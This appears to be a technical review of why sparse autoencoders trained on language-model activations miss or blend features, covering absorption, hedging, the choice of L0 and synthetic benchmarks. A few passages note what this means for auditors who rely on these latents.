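p₁₀ + (2 − δ)p₁₁

The expected sparsity penalty falls steadily from 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ with no absorption to p₁₁ + p₁₀ with full absorption (δ = 1), when the parent latent is silent whenever the child is present. With p₁₀ = 0.2 and p₁₁ = 0.1, it falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

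This version of the argument has a weakness. The child latent's decoder column grows from length 1 to length √2 as δ rises, whereas trainers usually fix the columns at length one. To apply that rule here, divide the child's column by √(1 + δ²) and multiply its activation by the same amount. When both features are present, the activations now add up to

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

The slope of this expression is −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), which is always negative because δ is smaller than √(1 + δ²). Absorption therefore still lowers the sparsity penalty, although the reduction is about two-fifths smaller.

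| δ | Parent latent when both features are present | L1 cost, free column length | L1 cost, unit-length columns | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.3 |

The last column applies to SAEs whose sparsity penalty counts active latents, such as the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope. Partial absorption doesn't lower this penalty, since both latents still fire, but full absorption reduces the count by one on every input that contains the child feature. In a TopK SAE, full absorption frees a slot for another latent that can improve the reconstruction.

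The "blue square" latent described earlier reduces activity in the same way, but it requires a larger dictionary, whereas absorption requires no additional latent once the SAE has one for the child feature. Wider SAEs absorb more, possibly because they have room for latents that respond to single words, and each of these can represent its word's first letter in place of the first-letter latent.

The calculation compares solutions within only one family. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the best possible SAE would absorb features. Experiments with known features are needed to see whether training moves toward absorption.

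### Small SAEs trained on known features

Chanin and colleagues generated data from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and used it to train an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered every direction. The researchers then made the second feature occur only with the first, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

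Features in a language model vary in strength, so the researchers also varied the parent's strength. In the examples they list, the child had a strength of 1. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1.00, at 0.12 when it was 0.90, and not at all when it was 0.75. These values fit a child latent that always supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction, with the parent latent supplying any shortfall. With 0.78, the unit-length formula gives √(1 + 0.78²), or 1.27, for the child latent's activation, which matches the value in the trained SAE.

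Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy either. When the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 if both features were present and at 1.00 if the parent was alone. Full absorption would have increased reconstruction error, because the child latent would have added the parent's direction to inputs that did not contain it.

The effect does not depend on the L1 penalty. A BatchTopK SAE with 12 latents showed the same pattern when trained on 12 features, two of which formed a hierarchy.

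### Absorbing latents that are not narrower versions of the parent

In the derivation, the absorbing latent represents a narrower concept that lies entirely within the parent concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), using 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from the SAEBench benchmark and about 169,000 tokens from the first-letter task. They treated each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires and compared these sets directly.

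In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that begin with S. A latent for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which does not begin with S. For 99.99% of the absorbing latents, the latent's set of tokens was neither a subset nor a superset of the parent latent's. About half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not begin with the parent's letter. Many absorbing latents represented a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

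The labels on the letter latents were slightly inaccurate too. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the latent for S was closer to "S near the start" than to "starts with S". Inaccurate labels may therefore explain some of the gaps, but they cannot explain why a latent for "S near the start" does not fire on words that begin with "st".

The parent latent also went silent for a different reason in the TopK SAEs than in the derivation. In the derivation, the parent's encoder row subtracts the child's direction, so the parent's score falls to zero. In the TopK SAEs, the parent usually still had a positive score, but it was not among the k highest. Even latents that are often active without the parent could therefore displace it.

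L0 strongly affected this competition. As it rose across the SAEs, the parent latent fired on a larger share of a child latent's tokens, going from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. At the upper end, however, the latents had become so broad that they also responded to unrelated tokens.

### A penalty at which one parent latent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word absorption for nearly the opposite outcome. In its example, fruit is a parent concept with apple, banana and pear as children. Under a strong enough penalty, a single latent for fruit replaces the latents for the individual fruits. In the first-letter case, the narrow latent survives and the broad one goes silent.

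In their model, each child's direction is v + αrᵢ. The vector v is the direction that the whole family shares, rᵢ is what distinguishes child i, and α sets the size of the difference. All of these vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Suppose that k children are present on an input (this k has nothing to do with TopK). The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent, and there are two simple ways to represent the input:

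- one latent per child, with no error and a penalty of λk
- a single parent latent, with a penalty of λ and an error of α²k, because all the individual differences are lost

The parent latent gives the lower loss when λ is greater than

α²k/(k − 1)

If α² = 0.25 and k = 4, the threshold for λ is one third. At λ = 0.2, the child latents give a loss of 0.8 and the parent latent gives 1.2, so the children survive. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 2.0 and 1.5, so the parent replaces the children.

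If only one child is present, there is no threshold, because the child and parent latents carry the same penalty and the child latent reconstructs the input better. This is true of the first-letter task, since a token cannot be "short" and "sun" at once. In the fruit example, the parent latent discards the differences between the fruits, which causes reconstruction error. In the first-letter derivation, reconstruction stays perfect and only the match between latents and features gets worse. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues recognise this difference and state that their threshold does not predict the gaps that the first-letter test measures.

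In 30 simulated settings, the switch to a parent latent occurred within about 5% of the penalty that the formula predicted. This check calculates the loss for the same two options that the formula compares, so it is weak evidence of what training would do. Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for individual differences, an option that the formula leaves out.

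The evidence from a language model is less direct. The researchers took families of words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and estimated a threshold for each family from the activations of Pythia-160M. They predicted that families with higher thresholds would show less absorption, and decided before the test that success required a correlation of −0.6 or stronger. The correlation was +0.41. They traced this to the effect of family size on their measure and developed a new measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder columns match the family's shared direction and the directions of its members. On families they had not used to develop it, the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. These results support the predicted ordering of families but do not show an SAE crossing the threshold, because the penalty never varied in these comparisons.

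### Absorbed solutions as places where training can stop

The first-letter derivation and *HiPACE* both compare solutions by their loss, but training may stop at a solution that doesn't have the lowest loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study this possibility in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty.

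The analysis starts from the pattern of which features activate which latents. While this pattern stays fixed, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. A partial minimum is a point where changing only one of them, within the same pattern, cannot lower the loss. The gradient there is zero, so training can stall, although changing both together might still lower the loss.

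Tang and colleagues' smallest example has two perpendicular features and two latents. The first latent fires for both features, its decoder column points halfway between them, and the second latent is dead. The autoencoder reconstructs each feature as (½, ½), an error of ½ per feature, even though two latents could represent both features perfectly. They prove that such solutions are common. An activation pattern has a partial minimum with a loss above zero if some encoder can produce the pattern, every feature activates exactly one latent, and at least one latent responds to several features.

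The theorem on absorption concerns a parent concept with several sub-concepts, such as "dog" and its breeds. Suppose one latent responds to border collies, golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. The proof scales down that latent's encoder row until the breed with the weakest activation falls below the firing threshold, then adds a latent for that breed alone. If that breed is the border collie, the SAE now has one latent for border collies and another that seems to mean "dog" but responds only to the other three breeds. By the earlier result, this pattern also has a partial minimum.

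The theory can explain why an SAE might remain in an absorbed state even without a penalty that favours it. It does not predict how often training ends up there, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee where gradient descent converges. The theory also fits the first-letter case imperfectly. It assumes features are so rare that inputs with two at once hardly matter, but the activation for "short" contains both the letter and the word. In the dog example, giving border collies their own latent improves the reconstruction because the shared latent then averages three breeds instead of four. The theorem may describe something closer to incomplete feature splitting.

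### What an auditor would see

The strongest examples for latent 6510 suggest the label "starts with S" and, like those for the American cities latent, don't show where the latent fails to fire. The examples for latent 1085 are all forms of "short", so its obvious label doesn't mention the letter. Both labels look right, and an auditor reading them has no reason to connect the two latents.

Choosing the SAE with the most precise first-letter latents would make them go silent more often. Across Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. In SAEBench, increasing the width from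 about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes.

The gaps also matter for changing a model's behaviour through its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B name the wrong letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best SAEs this had a substantial effect on average, but it changed the output completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this unevenness, because the letter latent is already off on an absorbed token. Switching it off does nothing, and the absorbing latent still supplies the true letter.

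A mismatch between a latent's encoder row and decoder column is a possible sign of absorption that can be checked without labels. In the derivation with full absorption, the two have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 for each latent, whereas without absorption they point the same way. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this mismatch but caution that it can have other causes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a way to measure absorption without training a probe, by counting the tokens on which a letter's latent fails to fire and another latent fires instead. Their counts closely tracked the probe-based rate, while the total number of tokens on which the letter's latent failed to fire hardly tracked it. But the method still requires knowing which tokens begin with each letter, and an auditor looking for deception has no comparable list.

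## Dictionaries with too few or too many active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present on an input. They argue that at any other value, an SAE learns directions that blend several features, even if its dictionary has room for all of them. Most people who train SAEs instead think of L0 as a trade-off, like the one seen in the letter latents, which gained recall and lost precision as L0 rose.

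### Five features and a small shortage

Their first simulation had five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions.

The researchers then set L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average L0 over a batch. They started this SAE from the correct directions, so a bad starting point could not explain any errors, but training still moved its latents away from those directions. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the same four latents picked up a negative component instead. Without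 correlations, the latents did not mix features. The mixing grew as L0 fell towards 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

The negative components may matter more in practice, because most topics in text rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom appear together.

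### Fifty features with L0 at 5, 11 and 18

A larger simulation had 50 perpendicular features with random correlations between them. The most common feature was present on about 35% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 was 11. An SAE trained at that L0 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the most distorted. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

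With an average of 5 active latents per input, the SAE cannot give every feature on an input its own latent, so each active latent has to represent more than one feature. With 18, it has more active latents than it needs, so different dictionaries can reconstruct the data about equally well, and the BatchTopK loss does not favour the one with the true directions.

### Why blending lowers the error

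Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about the shortage. The first concerns two perpendicular features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Its encoder rows equal its decoder columns, and it has no offsets. Suppose that both features have strength 1, that the first is present alone with probability p₁, and that both are present with probability p₁₂. Keep the second latent on the second feature, and tilt the first latent towards the second feature by an angle θ. If the first latent is the one that fires when both are present, the expected error is

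p₁ sin²θ + p₁₂(1 − sin 2θ)

With no tilt, this equals p₁₂, because the SAE loses the second feature whenever both are present. A small tilt lowers the second term in proportion to θ but raises the first only in proportion to θ². Some tilt therefore always helps if the features ever occur together. The best angle satisfies

tan 2θ = 2p₁₂/p₁

In the paper's example, p₁ and p₁₂ are both 0.4 and the second feature never occurs alone. The best tilt, about 32 degrees, cuts the error from 0.40 to 0.15. Moving the second latent as well can eliminate the error. If it points halfway between the features, one latent can reconstruct the first feature and the other can reconstruct the pair. This is the "blue square" solution again, but here it results from a limit on active latents.

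The second theorem covers a TopK SAE and any number of features. Whenever some inputs contain more than k features, there are inputs on which one latent fires while another feature is present but has no active latent. Tilting the first latent slightly towards the missing feature reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to the tilt, and increases the error on other inputs only in proportion to the tilt's square. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it.

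The theorems imply positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together, even uncorrelated ones, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing for uncorrelated features and negative mixing for anti-correlated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the sign of the mixing to the correlation, but the quantity in their proof is a product of two positive strengths, so it cannot be negative.

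The constant vector b, which the trained SAEs have and the theorems leave out, probably explains this. It can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input. When a latent fires, it then only has to add the difference from that average, which is positive if the missing feature is correlated with the latent's own feature, negative if it is anti-correlated and zero if it is independent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on data where a second, independent feature was present on 20% of inputs, and b contained that feature at a strength of 0.2.

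### The trouble with sparsity–reconstruction plots

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. If one design reconstructs better than another at the same L0, they count it as the better design.

In the 50-feature simulation, the wrong dictionary scores better on this comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with exactly the true directions, limited it to an L0 of 5, and measured its mean squared error on 100,000 samples. Its error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with blended latents had an error of 2.73. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, although their latents bore little resemblance to any feature. A training method that always found the true features would therefore score poorly on a plot restricted to low L0.

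Other simulations also show that a dictionary with good reconstruction does not always recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the design with the best reconstruction did not have the best latents.

Reconstruction is still informative, since an SAE that reconstructs badly must be missing something. The correct dictionary is also no longer at a disadvantage once L0 reaches the true value. But nobody knows that value for a language model, so readers can't tell which part of such a plot to trust.

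### Approaching the right value from above

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend starting training with L0 too high and lowering it slowly. If L0 drops below the correct value during training, even temporarily, the SAE can get stuck in a poor local minimum, and raising L0 again may not free it. Their procedure for adjusting L0 automatically during training worked very well on simulated data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, partly because a change in L0 takes many training steps to have a visible effect.

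JumpReLU SAEs sometimes reached the correct L0 without precise tuning of the sparsity coefficient λ. In the 50-feature simulation, a wide range of λ gave an L0 near 11. These SAEs used an Anthropic version of the method whose penalty levels off as an activation grows, so for strong activations it is close to a count of active latents.

The plateau in L0, the number of active latents, may depend on the simulated features having similar strengths. A penalty on L0 drops only contributions below a certain size, which grows with the penalty weight λ. If every contribution is close to 1, many values of λ will keep all of them and still discourage unnecessary activity. Language-model features probably vary much more in strength. If so, raising λ would remove them gradually, and L0 would have no clear plateau.

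### Measuring how much decoder columns overlap

To choose L0 for a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the true features. Their decoder-similarity score takes the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder columns, ignores its sign, and averages the results:

c = 2/(n(n − 1)) × the sum of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

Here n is the number of latents and dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i. The score rises when the same feature contributes to the decoder columns of many latents. Suppose two latents track perpendicular features, but a third feature contributes a component of 0.3 to one unit-length column and −0.3 to the other. The cosine similarity of the columns is then −0.09 instead of 0, which adds 0.09 to the sum.

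The score won't reach zero when there are more latents than dimensions. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. How the score changes with L0 matters more than how close it gets to zero.

In the 50-feature simulation, the score was lowest at the true L0. It was still roughly lowest there when the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced the feature directions to overlap.

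### An elbow near 200 in Gemma and Llama

The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens and three random seeds for each L0. They compared the score with results on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test whether a classifier can detect a named concept from only one or a few latents.

In both models, the score started high, fell steeply as L0 increased, and then levelled off. The elbow was at an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing was also best. The curve had a clear minimum on Llama, but at layer 5 of Gemma the lowest point was somewhere along a long, shallow stretch. At layer 12 of Gemma, where the researchers trained on a billion tokens, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

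The agreement with probing is useful evidence because the score uses no labels. Giving the classifier more active latents doesn't by itself explain the agreement, since probing got worse again at higher L0. But in the first-letter experiments on the same model, average F1 was best at a much lower L0, between 25 and 100. Those experiments used different SAEs and mostly judged a letter by its single best latent, whereas the probes at layer 12 could combine 16 latents. Spreading a concept over several latents therefore counts against an SAE much more in the first-letter experiments than in probing, so the best L0 may depend on how an auditor plans to use the latents.

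If the figure of about 200 is right, most released SAEs have too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, and found that most had an L0 below 100. Two more recent releases also have L0 targets below 200. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which covers SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, lists targets of 10–20, 30–60 and 90–150. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for seven Qwen models, offers only 50 and 100. However, the right L0 may be different for these models.

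Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect, but do not test, that low L0 also helps explain why steering (adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour) often gives disappointing results. A blended direction would change several features at once, perhaps in combinations that never occurred in training. A negative component would be worse, because the opposite of a feature's direction may not mean anything.

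They also note that the score can't identify an exact L0 when its curve is flat over a wide range, so they trust it more for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The score doesn't fully agree with probing, especially at high L0, and they advise using both where labels exist. They think the score is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where there may be no labelled concepts to probe for. Other rules for choosing L0 exist, including some based on description length. The language-model evidence comes from a few layers of two small models, and the simulations assume that every feature is a single direction.

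### One L0 for latents with different needs

The same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for this at layer 12 of Gemma by measuring how strongly ordinary activations project onto each decoder column. A clean latent should have a near-zero projection on most inputs, because its feature is usually absent. A blended latent will have larger positive and negative projections, because it responds to every feature mixed into it.

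At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the projections were widely spread around zero. At 200 they were much more concentrated. At 750 the central peak was narrower still, but a separate group of projections appeared above 10. The researchers think some latents had become cleaner at this setting while others had started to mix features.

The cause may be BatchTopK's single threshold. Suppose one latent should fire when its encoder score is above 2, and another when its score is above 0.5. With a shared threshold of 1, the first wrongly fires at scores between 1 and 2, and the second fails to fire at scores between 0.5 and 1. Raising L0 lowers the threshold, which reduces the second latent's errors but increases the first's.

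A BatchTopK SAE can partly compensate by adjusting each latent's encoder offset c. Lowering the first latent's offset by 1 would make it fire at the right time, but it would also reduce every activation by 1, making the latent's contribution to the reconstruction too small. JumpReLU can raise a latent's threshold without changing the size of its activations. Anthropic's version of JumpReLU also trains the thresholds together with the other parameters, while BatchTopK's cut-off receives no gradient.

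The trained SAEs fit this account. BatchTopK encoders relied much more heavily on their offsets than JumpReLU encoders did, and JumpReLU thresholds varied more from latent to latent as L0 rose. At high L0, JumpReLU had a lower similarity score and clearly better probing results than BatchTopK, so setting L0 too high harms JumpReLU less. At low L0, the two designs did about equally badly.

### When the model itself does the mixing

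The similarity score flags overlap between latents as a possible problem. But related features may have overlapping directions in a language model, so a latent that looks mixed could be an accurate copy of a feature's direction.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how this can happen. They trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. Overlap between the directions for correlated words often helped the autoencoder, whereas the usual account of superposition treats overlap as noise that a network should minimise. For example, the direction for "December" partly pointed along the one for "Christmas", so the presence of "December" helped the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas".

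The autoencoder reconstructed the word "Beatles" fairly well in real passages but almost not at all when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction. This kind of overlap was most common when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as it usually does for language models. With enough dimensions, the directions became closer to perpendicular. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together from features that share them because they are related.

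If language models do this, related latents in the correct dictionary would overlap somewhat, and the L0 with the lowest similarity score might not be the best. The simulation with 50 features in 40 dimensions does not resolve this, because its features overlapped for lack of space, not because they were correlated.

The objection doesn't apply to changes with L0, because retraining an SAE with a different L0 leaves the model's own directions the same. If a component of "December" appears in the "Christmas" latent only when L0 is low, the change must come from the SAE. The steep rise in the score at low L0 is therefore good evidence of a fault in the SAE, while the overlap that remains at an L0 of 200 could come from either the SAE or the model.

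### Feature hedging when there are too few latents

The mixing at low L0 is one form of feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues earlier studied the other form, in which the SAE has too few latents.

Their simplest experiments used two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied when the second one appeared.

| Relation between the features | Second present when first is present | Second present when first is absent | What the latent learned besides the first feature | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
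|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing | None needed |
| Second occurs only with first | 20% | 0% | A positive component of the second | Does not help |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A positive component of the second | Can remove the mixing |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A negative component of the second | Does not help |

The penalty helps only in the third case because mixing causes extra activity only there. A latent with a positive component of the second feature also fires when that feature is present alone. In the second case, the second feature is never present alone, and in the fourth, the negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

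The formula from the first theorem also applies to the second case, since an SAE with one latent has the same constraint as an SAE that can use only one latent at a time. The first feature appears alone on 20% of inputs and both appear on 5%, so tan 2θ is 0.5. The latent should contain 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first. In the trained SAE, the ratio was about 0.25.

With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with the low penalty that had previously allowed mixing. Correlation alone was therefore not enough to cause mixing. When one feature occurs only with the other, a second latent would lead to absorption instead. Unlike absorption, hedging changes the encoder row and decoder column in roughly the same way.

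### Squared error as the cause

Squaring the error makes one large mistake cost more than several small ones, so a latent gains by being slightly wrong often if that makes it less wrong occasionally. In an earlier post, Chanin and colleagues tested this by switching to the unsquared length of the error partway through training, a method they call snap loss. For one latent and a feature that occurs only with another, the expected loss becomes

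p₁ sin θ + p₁₂(cos θ − sin θ)

for tilts of up to 45 degrees. At θ = 0 the slope is p₁ − p₁₂, so the correct direction is a local minimum as long as the first feature occurs alone more often than with the second.

Snap loss removed hedging in the simplest simulations but failed when correlations were stronger, or when a parent feature never occurred without one of its children. In SAEs trained on a language model, it made no clear difference to reconstruction or benchmark scores. The researchers could not tell whether hedging in these SAEs was too strong for snap loss to remove or too weak to notice.

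### Hedging in language models

Language-model SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so they should hedge to some extent. To measure this without a list of true features, Chanin and colleagues added latents to a trained SAE and tracked how the old ones changed. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, it should lose that part. They looked only at decoder columns, because absorption would change an old latent's encoder but not its decoder column.

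Their measure, the hedging degree, works as follows:

1. Add 64 latents to a trained SAE and continue training. Train a copy without the new latents on the same tokens.
2. For each old latent, take the difference between its decoder columns in the two versions.
3. Measure how much of that difference lies in the space spanned by the new latents, subtract the result for 64 random directions, and average over the old latents.

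On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree fell sharply as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. It was especially high at 4,096 latents and below. In one example, a new latent responded to style sheets linked from web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

The earlier post reports a more direct measurement from an SAE that grew from 64 to 512 latents in steps of 64. About 40–50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size. An auditor who widens a dictionary should therefore expect the existing latents to change direction.

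The hedging degree depended much less on L0 than on width, although it was somewhat higher for BatchTopK SAEs at very low L0. The measure may be poor at detecting a shortage of active latents, which could explain the apparent conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*. Adding 64 latents to a BatchTopK SAE doesn't let more latents fire at once, so the old latents still have to represent features that have no active latent of their own.

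### Width changes the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied both shortages together by training SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. An SAE this narrow reduces its error most by representing the 25 most common features, an average of 7.6 of which are present in each input. The latents were cleanest and the similarity score was lowest near an L0 of 7.6. Even then, the latents contained components of the 25 features that had no latent, so choosing the right L0 for a narrow dictionary reduces this mixing but does not eliminate it.

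By this reasoning, a wider SAE should usually have a higher L0. Widening a dictionary while keeping L0 fixed may reduce one kind of mixing and increase the other. Changing both avoids this problem but makes the SAEs harder to compare. For each of its two mixture-of-experts models, *Qwen-Scope* provides one SAE with about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 50, and another with about 128,000 latents and an L0 of 100. If a latent appears in only one of them, an auditor cannot tell whether the width or the L0 is responsible.

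## Simulated data: good reconstruction without the true features

The 50 features that an SAE recovered at the right L0 were all perpendicular to each other. Researchers have recently built larger simulations with more features than dimensions. Most of the SAEs trained on them reconstruct the data well but find few of the features that generated it.

### Perfect reconstruction from arbitrary directions

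An SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly without learning anything about the features. For example, if the activations have 64 dimensions, the SAE's 128 decoder columns could be any 64 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Each latent's activation would be the input's component along its direction, or zero if that component is negative. The latents' contributions would then always add up to the input, whatever generated it, with at most 64 latents active at once.

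A dictionary of 256 latents is large enough for this solution, so only the sparsity penalty or a limit on active latents can favor the true features over it.

### 256 features in 64 dimensions

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on safety problems and points them to a public repository of open questions. One of these questions is when an SAE recovers known features and when it merges features that occur together. The experiment specified for it has 11 levels of nesting, five penalties and three widths, or 165 combinations, each with 20 random starts. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran ten of these combinations exactly as specified, for 200 training runs in total.

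Each feature in the data is one of 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, and the features are grouped into 128 pairs. In a nested pair, the child feature appears only when its parent does. Ordinary features appear on one input in 32, and nested children on one in 1,024. Each feature has a strength between 1 and 2 when present. If half the pairs are nested, an input contains about six features on average. The model is a plain SAE with an L1 penalty.

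The experiment defines three outcomes:

- recovery: every feature has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95
- merging: a latent lies within 0.05 of a weighted sum of two features and isn't close to either one alone
- splitting: two or more latents have a similarity of at least 0.95 with the same feature

None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merged latent. Only 44 matched any feature. Yet the squared reconstruction error was about 0.1% of the input's squared length or less. Plascencia calls this combination of accurate reconstruction, poor alignment and far too many active latents the diffuse phase.

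The results below are for the six combinations in which half the pairs were nested and λ or the width varied.

| Latents | λ | Features matched | Features with similarity of 0.90 or more | Median best similarity | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.0% | 2.2 | 0.47 | 80 |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.1% | 9.6 | 0.51 | 75 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 15.4 | 0.57 | 78 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.5% | 23.1 | 0.73 | 115 |
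| 256 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.58 | 122 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 3.6% | 34.3 | 0.71 | 120 |

Every run had a higher median best similarity than the roughly 0.34 expected from 256 random directions, so the latents had learned something. But the inputs contained about six features, and all of these SAEs used more active latents than the 64 that the arbitrary dictionary above needed.

### Effects of penalty, width and nesting

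Alignment was best at λ = 0.003, the second-highest penalty, and worse at higher and lower values. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 increased L0, the number of active latents, from 78 to 122. L0 can rise under a stronger L1 penalty because that penalty is based on the size of the activations, not the number of active latents. Anyone who raises λ should therefore check that L0 falls.

Doubling the width had the largest effect on the share of features matched, which rose from 0.1% to 3.6%, though the penalty had a larger effect on median similarity. Having more latents to choose from explains little of the rise in matches, since the median similarity for random directions would increase only from 0.34 to 0.37. Only the wider SAEs split features, in 5 of 20 runs. Plascencia puts their activity at 9.9 times the true density, but this ratio compares the share of latents active with the share of true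 features present, and the two dictionaries differ in size. By count, the wider SAEs activated about 20 times as many latents as there were features present. Across all ten combinations, Plascencia's density ratios range from 9.9 to 27.9.

Nesting made little difference. At the highest penalty, median similarity was 0.58 with no nested pairs and 0.47 when every pair was nested. This is a weak test because hardly any feature aligned well at that penalty, with or without nesting. Nesting also makes the child features 32 times rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of rarity.

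### Longer training, minibatches and the full grid

Plascencia tested two ordinary explanations for the poor recovery, using the sparsity penalty that gave the best alignment. The first was too little training, but doubling the number of updates raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729.

The second was the optimiser. The specified experiment computes each update from all 262,144 training inputs, whereas people normally train SAEs on small batches. With batches of 4,096, the median similarity levelled off at 0.739, and training took about ten minutes instead of ten hours.

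The faster method made it practical to run all 165 combinations, which added 3,300 runs. None produced a recovery or a merge. A third of them could not have recovered everything, because they had only 128 latents for 256 features. The best combination, with 512 latents, λ = 0.001 and no nesting, matched 4.6% of the features. With every pair nested, the best combination matched 4.5%, which is better evidence that nesting matters little here.

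These results may not carry over to other SAEs, because Plascencia used only one design, with no method for reviving dead latents, and one random draw of the true directions. The zero for merging is also less informative than the zero for recovery. A latent can pass the recovery test with a stray component of up to 0.31, but the merging test allows only 0.05, so a blend of two features that was as noisy as a typical "recovered" latent would not count as a merge.

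### The conflict with theory

Levine's research agenda includes a proof that the best dictionary for two nested features merges them, with one latent for the parent and another for the parent and child together. This resembles the absorbed solutions described earlier. Plascencia's SAEs did not merge features this way, even when every pair was nested.

The proof assumes that each input gets the best possible activations for the dictionary, while an SAE's encoder has to compute them in one step. Plascencia also used 256 features instead of two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training missed the best solution to its objective. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the number of features, the finite data or how training proceeded explains the difference.

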